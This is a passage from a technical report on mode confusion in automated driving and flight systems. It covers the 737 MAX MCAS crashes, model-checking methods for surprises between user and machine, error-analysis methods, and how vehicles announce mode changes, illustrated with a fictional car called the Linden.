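| Stand-by | The driver switches the system on, brakes in Assist, or takes over from Pilot; or Assist detects a limit | The driver presses a lit Assist or Pilot button, or the main switch | Drive | As in Off; an unlit button has no effect |
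| Assist | The driver presses the lit Assist button in Stand-by | The driver brakes or selects Pilot, the car detects a limit or failure, or the driver ignores the final warning to pay attention | Hold the wheel, watch the road and correct the car where necessary | The car keeps its lane, speed and distance but may miss a hazard; steering or accelerating overrides it only for as long as the driver does so |
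| Pilot | The driver presses the lit Pilot button in Stand-by or Assist | The driver takes over by steering firmly, braking or accelerating, or the car issues a takeover request | Stay awake, in the seat and able to drive | The car handles all traffic situations in its domain, and the driver may look away |
| Takeover request | Pilot approaches a limit or detects a failure | The driver takes over, or 10 seconds pass | Take over now | The car keeps driving for up to 10 seconds, with a sound and a vibrating seat, and does not return to Pilot even if the cause disappears |
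| Stopping | The driver does not respond to a takeover request or to Assist's final warning, or a serious Pilot failure leaves no time for a request | The driver takes over | Take over if able | The car switches on its hazard lights, slows down and stops, on the hard shoulder if it can reach it |

The full document would add to the table each message, speed and sensor involved. It would also explain how each system deals with being unable to detect ice before a wheel slips. In Assist, the document can make the driver responsible for watching for ice and switching the system off. In Pilot, there may be nobody watching the road, so the designers have to deal with the problem themselves. They chose a temperature limit, which the car can measure, and Pilot requests a takeover as the air cools towards 3 °C. This will annoy drivers on many cold, dry days, and it still leaves the risk of ice in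 slightly warmer air, which the applicant has to assess and justify.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes involved a function that most pilots did not know existed. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres close to a stall, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter when certification rules required it to feel heavier. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tailplane, to push the nose down.

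MCAS originally acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors measured both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) and a high load on the aircraft. It could move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing removed the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger MCAS. If the pilot countered it with the electric trim switches, it could act again five seconds after the pilot released them, so the total movement could exceed 2.5 degrees.

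In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep differences from the older 737 small, because airlines did not want to pay for simulator training. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the wider range in which MCAS operated. One of the pilots was the only individual charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2019 an international panel chaired by Christopher Hart, the former NTSB chairman, found that information about MCAS had reached separate parts of the FAA in fragments, which made the system's effects hard to recognise.

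Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would respond within about four seconds, trim against it and, if it persisted, follow the existing runaway-stabiliser checklist, which involved two cut-out switches. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS by mistake. The test pilots therefore did not face the resulting stall warning or conflicting speed and altitude readings. According to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020), one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

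MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second. The original version would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, so a slow response from the pilot would have been no worse than a quick one. With the higher limit of 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser moved about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reached the limit in just over nine. This made the pilot's speed of response far more important, but Boeing did not revisit its assumption about that response.

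On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. Soon afterwards the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and had stopped the stabilizer movement with the cut-out switches. The manual described an "AOA DISAGREE" alert that would have pointed to the faulty sensor, but because of a software error the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which this one lacked.

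About a week after the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both listed the symptoms and referred pilots to the checklist, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the function to airlines a few days later. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the electric trim, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

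MCAS had a design fault as well as poor documentation. It could push the nose down repeatedly on the readings of a single sensor, which no manual could make safe, and the second crash happened after Boeing had disclosed the system. Certifiers still needed the full description as much as pilots did. An FAA engineer who read the short entry "Acts on one sensor, moves the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and repeats" in 2016 would have had good reason to object.

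Before the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors, act only once for each high-angle event, and let pilots overcome it with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path or operates critical controls without a command from the crew, and to report later changes. The FAA must ensure that flight manuals describe these systems and what crews should do when they fail. The Act also covers the mode annunciations of autopilots and autothrottles.

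In 2023 the FAA proposed guidance on identifying the information that manufacturers must disclose. In 2024 it revised its general rule on system safety assessments and the accompanying circular, AC 25.1309-1B, though work on that revision had begun long before the crashes.

### How much to tell users

A manual can rightly leave some things out, because pilots and drivers have limited time and memory, and describing every software state would make the information they need hard to find. MCAS was supposed to work unnoticed, so it may have seemed like underlying logic that crews didn't need to know about.

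A sensible rule is to tell users about any behaviour, including behaviour after a failure, that can move the vehicle against their intentions, change their duties or change the effect of a control. MCAS meets the first condition, however rarely Boeing expected it to act. The filter that smooths the Linden's camera image meets none of the conditions and can be described in the specification alone.

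Paragraph 5.6 of R171 requires the manufacturer to provide, in addition to the manual, free information in non-technical language about the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities and limits, its modes and the transitions between them, how to override it, and what its messages mean. The information must also explain what the car does at and beyond its boundaries and after failures, and it must not mislead customers about the level of automation. But according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand it.

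Information does seem to help drivers who receive it. *FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, a German automotive research report, found that hands-free systems caused no more mode confusion than hands-on ones when drivers had learned about their role and the system's functions beforehand. A Linden driver needs to know before setting off that Assist requires constant supervision, that Pilot does not, and that Assist cannot detect ice. The car can provide most of the other information when it becomes relevant, and the full document can be available to anyone who wants it.

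### Testing the document

A certifier can test whether the document is adequate. A competent reader who has never seen the code, driven the car or talked to the designers studies it. Someone else writes new scenarios, and for each one the reader predicts the next mode, the car's movement, the message and the driver's duty, or says that the document doesn't give the answer. The testers run the same scenarios on the real system or a validated simulator and compare the results with the predictions. A wrong prediction counts as a failure of the document, the system or both until someone finds the cause.

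Scenarios in which two things happen at once are the most useful, because engineers tend to describe events one at a time. R171 had a gap of this kind, and a draft amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to describe what the system does if the driver stops paying attention during a manoeuvre.

The Linden's table is ambiguous about what the main switch does in Pilot. Suppose the driver is reading in Pilot and accidentally presses the switch. One reader could predict from the first row that the system will turn off, which would leave a car at 110 km/h with nobody driving. Another could reasonably predict that nothing will happen, because the Pilot row does not list the switch among the things that end the mode. Their disagreement would expose the problem before anyone started the car. The applicant could then make the switch trigger a takeover request in Pilot and correct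 both rows.

If a reader of the document makes no mistakes in 60 scenarios drawn at random from a defined set, the testers can be 95% confident that the reader's error rate for that set is below about 5%. This result does not apply to scenarios outside the set, or to drivers, who have to remember the document while the car is moving. If the reader succeeds only because the document runs to 300 pages and covers every exception, the applicant should simplify the car's behavior.

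The 737 MAX manual of early 2018 would have failed a test of whether readers could predict what the aircraft does when the left angle-of-attack sensor reads 20 degrees too high and the pilot, flying by hand, retracts the flaps. A careful reader might have predicted a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, but nothing in the manual indicated that the stabiliser would repeatedly push the nose down.

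## Checking the mode logic for possible surprises

A reader can test the expected-behaviour document on 60 scenarios, but even a small mode table allows many thousands of sequences of button presses and other events. An analyst can search these sequences before anyone builds a prototype, by modelling both the machine's logic and the user's understanding of it and looking for where the two models differ.

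### Two models run together

In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a method for checking mode logic for possible surprises. They describe the machine as a state machine, which is a list of states with rules for which event leads from one state to another. They describe the user's understanding as a second state machine, usually a simpler one because nobody needs to remember every detail. The analyst also notes what each state of the machine requires of the user, such as supervising it or taking over.

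The analyst starts both models together, feeds them the same events and records each resulting pair of states, called a joint state. The user's model fails if it predicts one state and the machine enters another. It also fails if it merges machine states that require different actions and the display does not distinguish them, because the user cannot tell which action is right. If neither failure occurs in any reachable joint state, the user's simplified model is good enough for the task.

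### A Linden driver who merges two modes

A driver of the Linden, the fictional car, might think of Assist and Pilot as a single state, "automated", in which the car drives and the driver may read. The other four states in the driver's mental model match the car's. The driver expects "automated" to end only when the driver brakes, the car issues a takeover request, or the car stops by itself. The driver also expects a touch on the accelerator to override the car only briefly, as it does in Assist. While reading, this driver notices a takeover request, which comes with a sound and a vibrating seat, but misses messages on the dashboard.

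Turning the mode table into a state machine shows that the table does not specify which mode follows when the driver takes over after the car has stopped because the driver ignored Assist's final warning. The example assumes the car enters Stand-by, and it leaves out the main switch except at the start of the journey. Six car modes and five driver beliefs make 30 pairs, of which nine can occur.

| Car's mode | Driver's belief | What the car needs | Result |
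|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | A driver | Safe |
| Stand-by | Stand-by | A driver | Safe |
| Off | Stand-by | A driver | Safe, but the driver waits for a button that will not light up |
| Pilot | Automated | A driver who is awake and available | Safe |
| Assist | Automated | Constant supervision | The driver may be reading |
| Stand-by | Automated | A driver | The driver may be reading, and nothing is steering |
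| Off | Automated | A driver | The driver may be reading, and nothing is steering |
| Takeover request | Takeover request | A driver within 10 seconds | Safe if the driver responds |
| Stopping | Stopping | A driver, if able | As designed |

The driver can reach the combination of Assist and "automated" by pressing one button. On a cold morning the Pilot button is unlit, so the driver presses the lit Assist button beside it and starts reading a book.

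The combination of Stand-by and "automated" is harder to foresee. It can arise when Assist detects a limit and drops out while the driver is reading. It can also arise from Pilot, where the driver is allowed to read. The driver touches the accelerator to get past a lorry and goes back to the book, but accelerating ends Pilot altogether. Each row of the mode table is clear about what the accelerator does, but a reviewer checking the rows one by one could easily miss that the effect differs between them.

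A light on the steering wheel that comes on only in Pilot would help drivers tell the two merged modes apart. They could learn to check it every time before looking away, which is when the difference matters. When the analyst runs the models again, one dangerous route remains. A driver who has checked the light and is reading may accidentally nudge the accelerator, which ends Pilot.

The logic could therefore be changed so that, if the driver is not looking at the road, a nudge on the accelerator triggers a takeover request while Pilot keeps driving. The Nagoya crash showed that firm steering or braking must still work at once, so the car should give the same sound and vibration in those cases too. With both changes, the search finds no state in which a driver who follows the light is reading while the car needs supervision. A driver who ignores the light can still read in Assist until its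 warnings take effect, and only experiments with people can show how many drivers would.

### Letting a computer search

A person can check nine joint states by hand, but checking real systems requires a computer. In model checking, a program explores every state that a finite model can reach and, if a stated condition fails, prints the steps that led to the failure. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88.

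Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to capture it. Shortly after 4,000 feet the autopilot entered altitude capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This mode change disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode with nothing armed to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture function had armed and then disarmed, and the only sign was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window.

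Rushby's model of the autopilot had two variables, its vertical mode and whether capture was armed. The pilot's model had only one variable, and in it capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The program took a quarter of a second to find the three steps that lead to the surprise: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

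Nancy Leveson of MIT and Everett Palmer of NASA had already found the same flaw by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft levelled off. When Rushby tried this repair, the program found a new surprise, in which a pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb would unknowingly disarm the capture. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, and the program found another surprise, in which pressing the capture button again after capture mode had begun would disarm the function while the aircraft kept levelling off. After Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, the two models agreed in all seven reachable states. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but they had not reported the altitude hold problem in their manual analysis.

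Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. The program naturally found many errors. They no longer affected the pilot's actions once the model included a light showing whether capture was armed and a pilot who checked it before each action. The Linden's light also relies on being checked before each action.

Rushby did not know how closely the model matched the real autopilot, so the exercise is better evidence that the method can find a real surprise than it is evidence about the MD-88. Other studies looked at Airbus aircraft, where continuously varying speed and height make the search much harder. In *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011) replaced the exact physics with rough relations between quantities. They illustrated the approach on a known problem that Airbus had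 since corrected, steering the search towards plausible scenarios that a detailed simulator could confirm. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with simulated pilots and automation to study the kind of automatic speed protection involved in the Tarom incident near Paris.

### Finding every way into a mode

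Past accidents suggested requiring the applicant to list every mode change that can occur without a direct command. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, show why a meeting of experts is unlikely to produce a complete list. They studied a representative specification of a flight guidance system, which calculates steering commands for the pilot or autopilot. The system's roll mode takes over by default when another mode ends, and the team began with nineteen known ways of entering it.

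The researchers first checked that each of the nineteen ways of entering roll mode worked, and often had to add exceptions, such as when the pilot pressed two buttons at once. They then used their tools to try to prove that there were no other ways. The proof failed and revealed two more. People who knew the specification well had missed both, although neither was surprising in hindsight.

Joshi and colleagues used the same approach to find what else each button does. Pressing the flight director switch could turn off the mode display. Whether it did depended partly on the state of the other pilot's flight director, which only the other pilot's screen showed. They thought this was probably not a major source of confusion. But the Asiana crash involved a similar dependence on two flight director switches, so such a dependence is worth rechecking even if it seems minor.

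They also proved that each combination of modes produced a different display. This is a useful minimum, but such a proof cannot establish that a tired pilot will see the difference. The Strasbourg panel, with its small label and decimal point, would have passed.

### Leveson's error-prone features

Leveson's research group instead listed the design features that tend to confuse people. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues give six categories in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, and the Linden has features from all six.

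| Feature | Example in the Linden |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | In the original mode table, the main switch might do one of two things in Pilot |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Accelerating ends Pilot but only briefly overrides Assist |
| Indirect mode change | Assist drops to Stand-by when it detects a limit |
| Lack of feedback | The display looks normal when Assist meets ice it cannot detect |
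| Limits on the user's authority | The car ignores the Pilot button below 3 °C |
| Unintended side effects | Steering firmly around a pothole in Pilot also ends speed control |

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the list on an invented descent system loosely based on the MD-11 airliner. If the aircraft went too fast, a message told the pilot to add drag, and the pilot had to extend the speed brakes. If it went too slowly, a similar message called for less drag, but the pilot did not have to act because the system would add thrust itself. A comparison of state machines would reveal no fault if the user's model contained both rules. The list still flags the design because people find inconsistent rules hard to learn and remember.

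The list therefore catches problems without requiring an exact guess about what the user believes. It also produces many false alarms, so someone still has to judge each item. Joshi and colleagues point out that designers cannot eliminate indirect mode changes without losing the benefits of automation, and the Linden's temperature limit is there for a good reason.

### Predicting human errors

State machines are good at exposing flaws in logic but poor at suggesting what people's hands and eyes will get wrong. After the 737 MAX crashes, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) knew of no industry guidance on how to analyse flight crew errors for certification. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) offers a method, which companies may adapt:

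1. Specialists in human factors, piloting, system design and safety break the crew's work into tasks.
2. They go through a list of error types for each task, such as doing it too late, doing it twice, using the wrong control or misreading information.
3. They describe what would happen in each phase of flight if nothing prevented or corrected the error, and rate the severity.
4. They identify features that block the error, help the crew correct it or limit its effects, and rate the severity again.

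For errors in normal conditions, GAMA recommends accepting a final rating of "major" or less on the scale that aviation uses for equipment failures. An error rated "hazardous" or "catastrophic" should lead to a change, unless the applicant can show that the error is not reasonably expected in service. Like the FAA's guidance, the method sets no numerical limit on the probability of crew errors. A guard over a switch makes an error less likely but no less severe, so it cannot improve the rating. It can only help the applicant argue that the error is not reasonably expected, and this exception could be applied loosely if the applicant alone decides which errors to expect.

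Applied to the Linden, the method would quickly identify the error of pressing Assist instead of Pilot, because "wrong control" is on the list, and it would do so before any test is possible. Even once testing is possible, a rare error may never occur in a simulator session, and asking participants to commit it would reveal what is being tested. But a driver who accelerates past a lorry in Pilot does exactly what the task requires, so the team would have to think of that driver's mistaken expectation without help from the list.

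GAMA also recommends considering one error at a time. That keeps the work manageable but could miss a combination of events like the one at Nagoya. Meyer and colleagues had already identified two general weaknesses in conventional safety assessment. It deals poorly with errors that spread through complex systems, and it assumes that causes follow one another in a line. The GAMA method shares at least part of this problem.

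### Looking beyond the vehicle

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts with the losses to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too short or too long a time. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why a controller might act in one of these dangerous ways. *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to operators whose inaccurate mental models lead them to give inappropriate commands.

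In the Linden, one dangerous omission is the driver's failure to steer after Assist has dropped out. The driver may believe that Pilot is on because a salesperson demonstrated Assist with folded arms, because advertisements use one name for both systems, or because the hire company removed the manual. None of these causes appears in the mode logic or in a list of slips. STPA can include them because its diagram can extend to organisations. For example, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) uses one diagram for operations and another for management to analyse the lowering of an aircraft's landing gear.

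STPA depends heavily on the analysts' imagination, so two teams may produce different results. It also gives no assurance that the analysts have considered every sequence of events, whereas checking every sequence is a model checker's main strength.

| Method | What it finds that the others tend to miss | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint models and model checking | Rare sequences of ordinary actions, and new surprises that a repair introduces | Slips, inattention and causes outside the model |
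| Leveson's list of features | Designs that are hard to learn, even if a perfectly informed user would cope | Which of the flagged features are dangerous in practice |
| Predictive human error analysis | Slips and misreadings in each task, with their severity | Correct actions based on a wrong expectation, and combinations of errors |
| STPA | Causes in training, marketing, management and communication between several controllers | Long or unusual sequences that nobody on the team imagines |

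An applicant with limited time could start with STPA to decide which interactions matter, use the joint model on the mode logic, and then run the error analysis on the tasks that remain dangerous. Leveson's list takes so little effort to use that there is little reason to leave it out.

### What a clean result is worth

A model checker that finds no surprises has searched only one model of the machine and one model of the user, and the model of the user is a guess. Rushby accepts this because the aim is to find designs that would mislead a plausible user, not to describe any individual's mind. The danger is that an applicant chooses a model in which the user understands everything.

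A certifier should therefore ask for several user models. One can come from the manual. Rodriguez and colleagues built theirs partly from a pilot's guide, and found that the guide and the system specification gave different conditions for starting a descent. Another can leave out rarely used rules, which people tend to forget. Rushby also suggests taking a user's model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, and checking it against another, such as the A340. For the Linden, the obvious choice is the model held by a driver who has just changed from another make of car. Even from a good set of models, a certifier can learn little about attention or whether the driver will remember the right rule in time.

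The machine's model has to be small enough to search. Each additional yes-or-no condition can double the number of states, so 25 conditions allow up to about 34 million. Rushby puts the practical limit at around 10 to 100 million states for programs that store each state separately, though programs that represent whole groups of states at once can often handle many more. Analysts also simplify the model. The Linden's model, for example, needs to record only whether the air is above or below 3 °C, not the exact temperature. If a simplification allows impossible sequences, the program may raise false alarms, but it will not miss a surprise for that reason. Leaving out something the real car can do is far more dangerous, because the program may then miss a surprise.

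*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes formal verification as proving properties of an "appropriately scaled model". The proof is only as good as the scaling, and there may be no adequate way to scale a model of the world outside the vehicle. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, argues that no finite model can accurately represent the real world, so analysts have to refine their simplifications, test widely and monitor the system in use.

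Learned components may not have clear modes to list. Alves and colleagues explain that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. If a neural network drove the Linden in Pilot, it might leave short gaps in dense traffic and long ones in light rain, without any variable in the software marking the change. A passenger could experience this as two modes, but the analyst's model would include only one. Verifying the network requires other methods. Designers can still keep the decisions to enter and leave Assist and Pilot in conventional code, which a model checker can search. A certifier would have good reason to insist that they do so.

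## Announcing modes, changes and intentions

Even if the mode logic is predictable, people have to find out which mode is active and notice when it changes. A requirement for mode annunciation should specify which states the system shows, where and for how long, what marks a change, and which changes need sound or touch as well as a visual signal.

### What a cockpit must show

Section 25.1329 of the US aviation rules covers autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust control. Paragraph (i), in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires the aircraft to indicate the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". A reversion is a return to a more basic mode, for instance after the loss of navigation data. This wording dates from 2006. The FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) required an indication of only the current mode, and only for autopilots that could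 take commands from navigation equipment.

Both versions reject the position of a selector switch as an indication. The switch shows which mode someone selected, but the autopilot may have failed to engage that mode or may have left it since. Likewise, a driver may remember pressing the Pilot button in the Linden five minutes ago, but the car may have changed mode since then.

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), better known as AC 25.1329-1C, says the display should show what the system is doing, what it will do next, and its targets, such as the selected speed and altitude. It should be in the pilot's forward field of view, with active and armed modes in different places and colours. When an armed mode becomes active, a box or flashing should draw attention to the change for a short time (the circular suggests ten seconds). Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes a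 display of this kind, with armed modes in white and active modes in green. When an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and appears in reversed colours for ten seconds.

The circular calls for a signal only when a change in the software matters to the crew's operation of the aircraft. Altitude capture needs a signal, however briefly it lasts, but the step from capturing the runway's radio beam to tracking it does not. The crew should also be able to see when a mode they selected has failed to engage and when two of their commands conflict, as when a pilot selects a climb and then sets an altitude below the aircraft. When commands conflict, the display should make clear what the autopilot will do by default.

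### When a label is not enough

The FAA has learned from service experience that mode labels can be too unclear or too easy to miss, especially when the crew are busy. Applicants should therefore consider what would happen if the crew failed to recognise a mode change, and add an alert where necessary. American guidance, collected in *Alert Functional Elements* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013), sorts alerts by urgency. Warnings and cautions require the crew's immediate awareness and must reach them through at least two senses. Advisories do not require immediate awareness, so they normally use only one.

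| Event | Signal |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disengages | A visual and auditory warning, distinct from all other cockpit warnings |
| The autothrust disengages | A caution |
| The system keeps protecting the aircraft from low speed | An alert with both sound and a visual signal |
| The autopilot drops out of approach mode but stays engaged | A sound, a visual alert or both |
| The autopilot is holding an aircraft that would be hard to control without it | Normally a caution or warning, early enough for the crew to prepare |

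The first two signals are required by law, and the others are recommended in guidance. The FAA calls the last one "bark before bite". An autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing or a badly trimmed tailplane without the pilot noticing, until it reaches its limit and disconnects and the aircraft suddenly rolls or pitches. At Nagoya the crew had no direct warning that the tailplane was far out of trim, and an alert of this kind might have shown them why the aircraft would not descend.

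The autothrust caution would not necessarily have helped the Asiana crew, because the rule ties it to disengagement and their autothrottle had changed to HOLD without disengaging. An applicant could satisfy the rule and still indicate such a change to the crew only with a mode label. An alert tied to the loss of speed control would cover this case.

### Whether pilots notice

In an experiment published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens studied how well the labels work. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator while the researchers tracked their eyes. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and height, far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice that the automation had changed mode. In other cases they looked at the label but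 did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

A brighter label could help with the first problem but not with the second. Twenty pilots are also too few to set a precise limit. Even if all 20 had noticed a particular change, the true miss rate among similar pilots could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Pilots can miss the highlight that marks a new mode. Suppose a pilot glances at the mode display at random, once every 30 seconds on average. The chance of a glance during a ten-second highlight is 1 − exp(−10/30), or 28%. A pilot who looks later sees the correct label but nothing to mark it as new. Flashing should improve these odds by catching the pilot's eye, but cockpit displays are poorly suited to it. Mark Nikolic, James Orr and Sarter reported in 2004 that people busy with a demanding visual task were more likely to miss the appearance of a green box if the things around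 it were moving or had a similar colour. On a primary flight display, the speed and altitude scales move constantly, and much of the display is already green.

In an experiment by Sklar and Sarter (1999), pilots who felt a vibration on the wrist detected unexpected mode changes more often, responded to them faster, and performed no worse on their other visual tasks.

A pilot who does not look at the mode label may still know which mode is active. Christina Björklund, Jens Alfredson and Sidney Dekker found in 2006 that crews often skipped the official mode-change call-outs and kept track in other ways, including from the aircraft's behaviour and each other's actions. This works well for expected changes. If a pilot has armed altitude capture and the aircraft levels off on time, missing the label does little harm. A small text label is therefore a reasonable way to confirm an expected change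 or to let the user check the mode when there is time, but it is weak protection against an unexpected change that removes a function the user relies on.

### What cars must show

The original text of R171 deals with confusion between systems more directly than the aviation rule. Paragraph 5.5.2.4 requires that the interface not cause mode confusion with the car's other systems. Paragraph 5.5.4.1.7 requires the status display of a supervised system to be "unambiguously distinguishable" from that of any automated driving system in the same car. The controls must also be easy to tell apart, for example by their shape, colour or spacing.

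These rules fit the Linden well, since a driver who mistakes Assist for Pilot may start reading while Assist is on. If both systems used the same steering-wheel icon, in green for Assist and blue for Pilot, an engineer could easily tell the icons apart side by side, but a driver would see only one at a time and have to remember what its colour meant. The Linden's separate light for Pilot makes a stronger case for compliance than colour alone would.

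Paragraph 5.5.4.1.1 lists what the system must tell the driver about: whether it is active or in stand-by, manoeuvres under way or planned, actions the driver has to take, limits it has reached or is approaching, and failures. Messages must be timely, with the most urgent first. The general rules let the manufacturer choose between visual signals, sound and touch, but in certain cases, such as when the system abandons a lane change, the regulation requires sound or vibration alongside a visual signal. If the whole system fails, it requires at least a visual warning.

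The regulation also discourages drivers from watching the instruments. The driver-monitoring rules do not count the dashboard as relevant to the driving task, so the system must ask a driver who looks at it for five seconds to look back at the road. That is sensible, but it means drivers are supposed to be looking away from the grey icon they need to notice. If the system stops steering or braking without a command from the driver, a certifier should require a signal the driver can hear or feel, even where the Official Journal of the European Union text leaves the choice open.

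### Labels, duties and nuisance alerts

Pilots supervise the aircraft in nearly every autopilot mode, so the mode display can mainly show what the autopilot is doing. A Linden driver's duties, however, change completely between modes. A new driver cannot tell from the product names "Assist" and "Pilot" whether it is safe to read, but could tell from "Watch the road" and "You may look away".

Plain statements also have drawbacks. They take longer to read, need translation, and can hide differences between modes that carry the same duty. A Linden driver has to drive in both Off and Stand-by, but the Assist and Pilot buttons can work only in Stand-by. Showing the duty in large type with the mode name beneath it would tell the driver both. The text must also stay true for as long as it is visible. "You may look away" would be dangerous if it remained on the screen for even a few seconds after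 Pilot ended.

Adding a sound to every change would soon make the sounds useless. Suppose Assist warns the driver whenever it predicts that it is approaching a limit. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it approaches a limit in 20 and gives a warning in 19 of those. It also gives a false warning in 1% of the other 9,980 minutes, or about 100 times. Only 19 of the 119 warnings, or 16%, are then correct, and drivers will learn to ignore them. Halving the false warnings would raise the share to 28% if Assist still caught 19 of the 20 limits. If it caught only 15, it would miss five instead of one.

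The applicant can partly avoid this dilemma by using the driver-monitoring camera. A driver who is already steering and watching the road needs less of an alert than one looking at a phone. The cockpit guidance collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation also suggests holding back less important alerts at busy moments. It advises against a general alerting tone for advisories and puts the number of distinct tones a crew can manage at fewer than ten. Drivers have much less training than pilots, so a car should probably use far fewer tones.

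For the Linden, a first version of the requirement could look like this.

| Change | Display | Sound or touch | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot becomes available | The Pilot button lights up | None | While Pilot is available |
| The driver starts Assist | "Watch the road", above the mode name | None | While Assist is active |
| The driver starts Pilot | The steering-wheel light and "You may look away" | One soft tone | While Pilot is active |
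| The driver presses an unlit button | The reason, such as "Pilot unavailable: too cold" | One short tone | 5 seconds |
| Assist drops to Stand-by at a limit | "Steer now" | Sound and vibrating seat | Until the driver steers |
| The driver ends Pilot by steering or braking | The wheel light goes out and "You are driving" appears | Sound and vibrating seat | 3 seconds, with the text remaining |
| Pilot requests a takeover | "Take over now" | Sound and vibrating seat | Until the driver takes over or the car stops |

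The same sound and vibration always mean that the driver must control the car, so a driver can respond correctly before working out which mode has ended. A soft tone marks the start of Pilot so that a driver who presses the wrong button and hears nothing may notice the mistake. The durations are starting points for tests with drivers. The requirement should also set a pass criterion, such as the share of drivers who respond correctly within a stated time.

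### Showing what the vehicle is about to do

A user who sees only a mode label has to work out what the vehicle will do next. The system can instead display the action, for example by drawing the planned path on the windscreen. The original R171 text called for at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of a manoeuvre the system starts on its own. At 110 km/h the car covers 92 metres in that time. The 01 series added provisions for such manoeuvres, and a separate amendment deleted references to them that could be misread, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A certifier should therefore take the notice period from the version that applies to the car.

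Displays of intention could also reveal a silent failure, in which the system misses a hazard and gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. Each driver had one of four displays: one with no added information, one with coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, one with a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and one with both the boxes and the line. Half of the drivers with each display drove by day and half by night.

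Every driver met six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. The car never prompted the driver to take over. The only clues on the windscreen were a missing box around the hazard or a green line that ran straight through it.

| Compared with no added display | Boxes around detected objects | Planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' own rating of their awareness (observed range 2.3 to 7) | Higher by 0.61 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
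| Trust in the system (observed range 0 to 91) | No significant difference | Higher by 16 | Higher by 21 |

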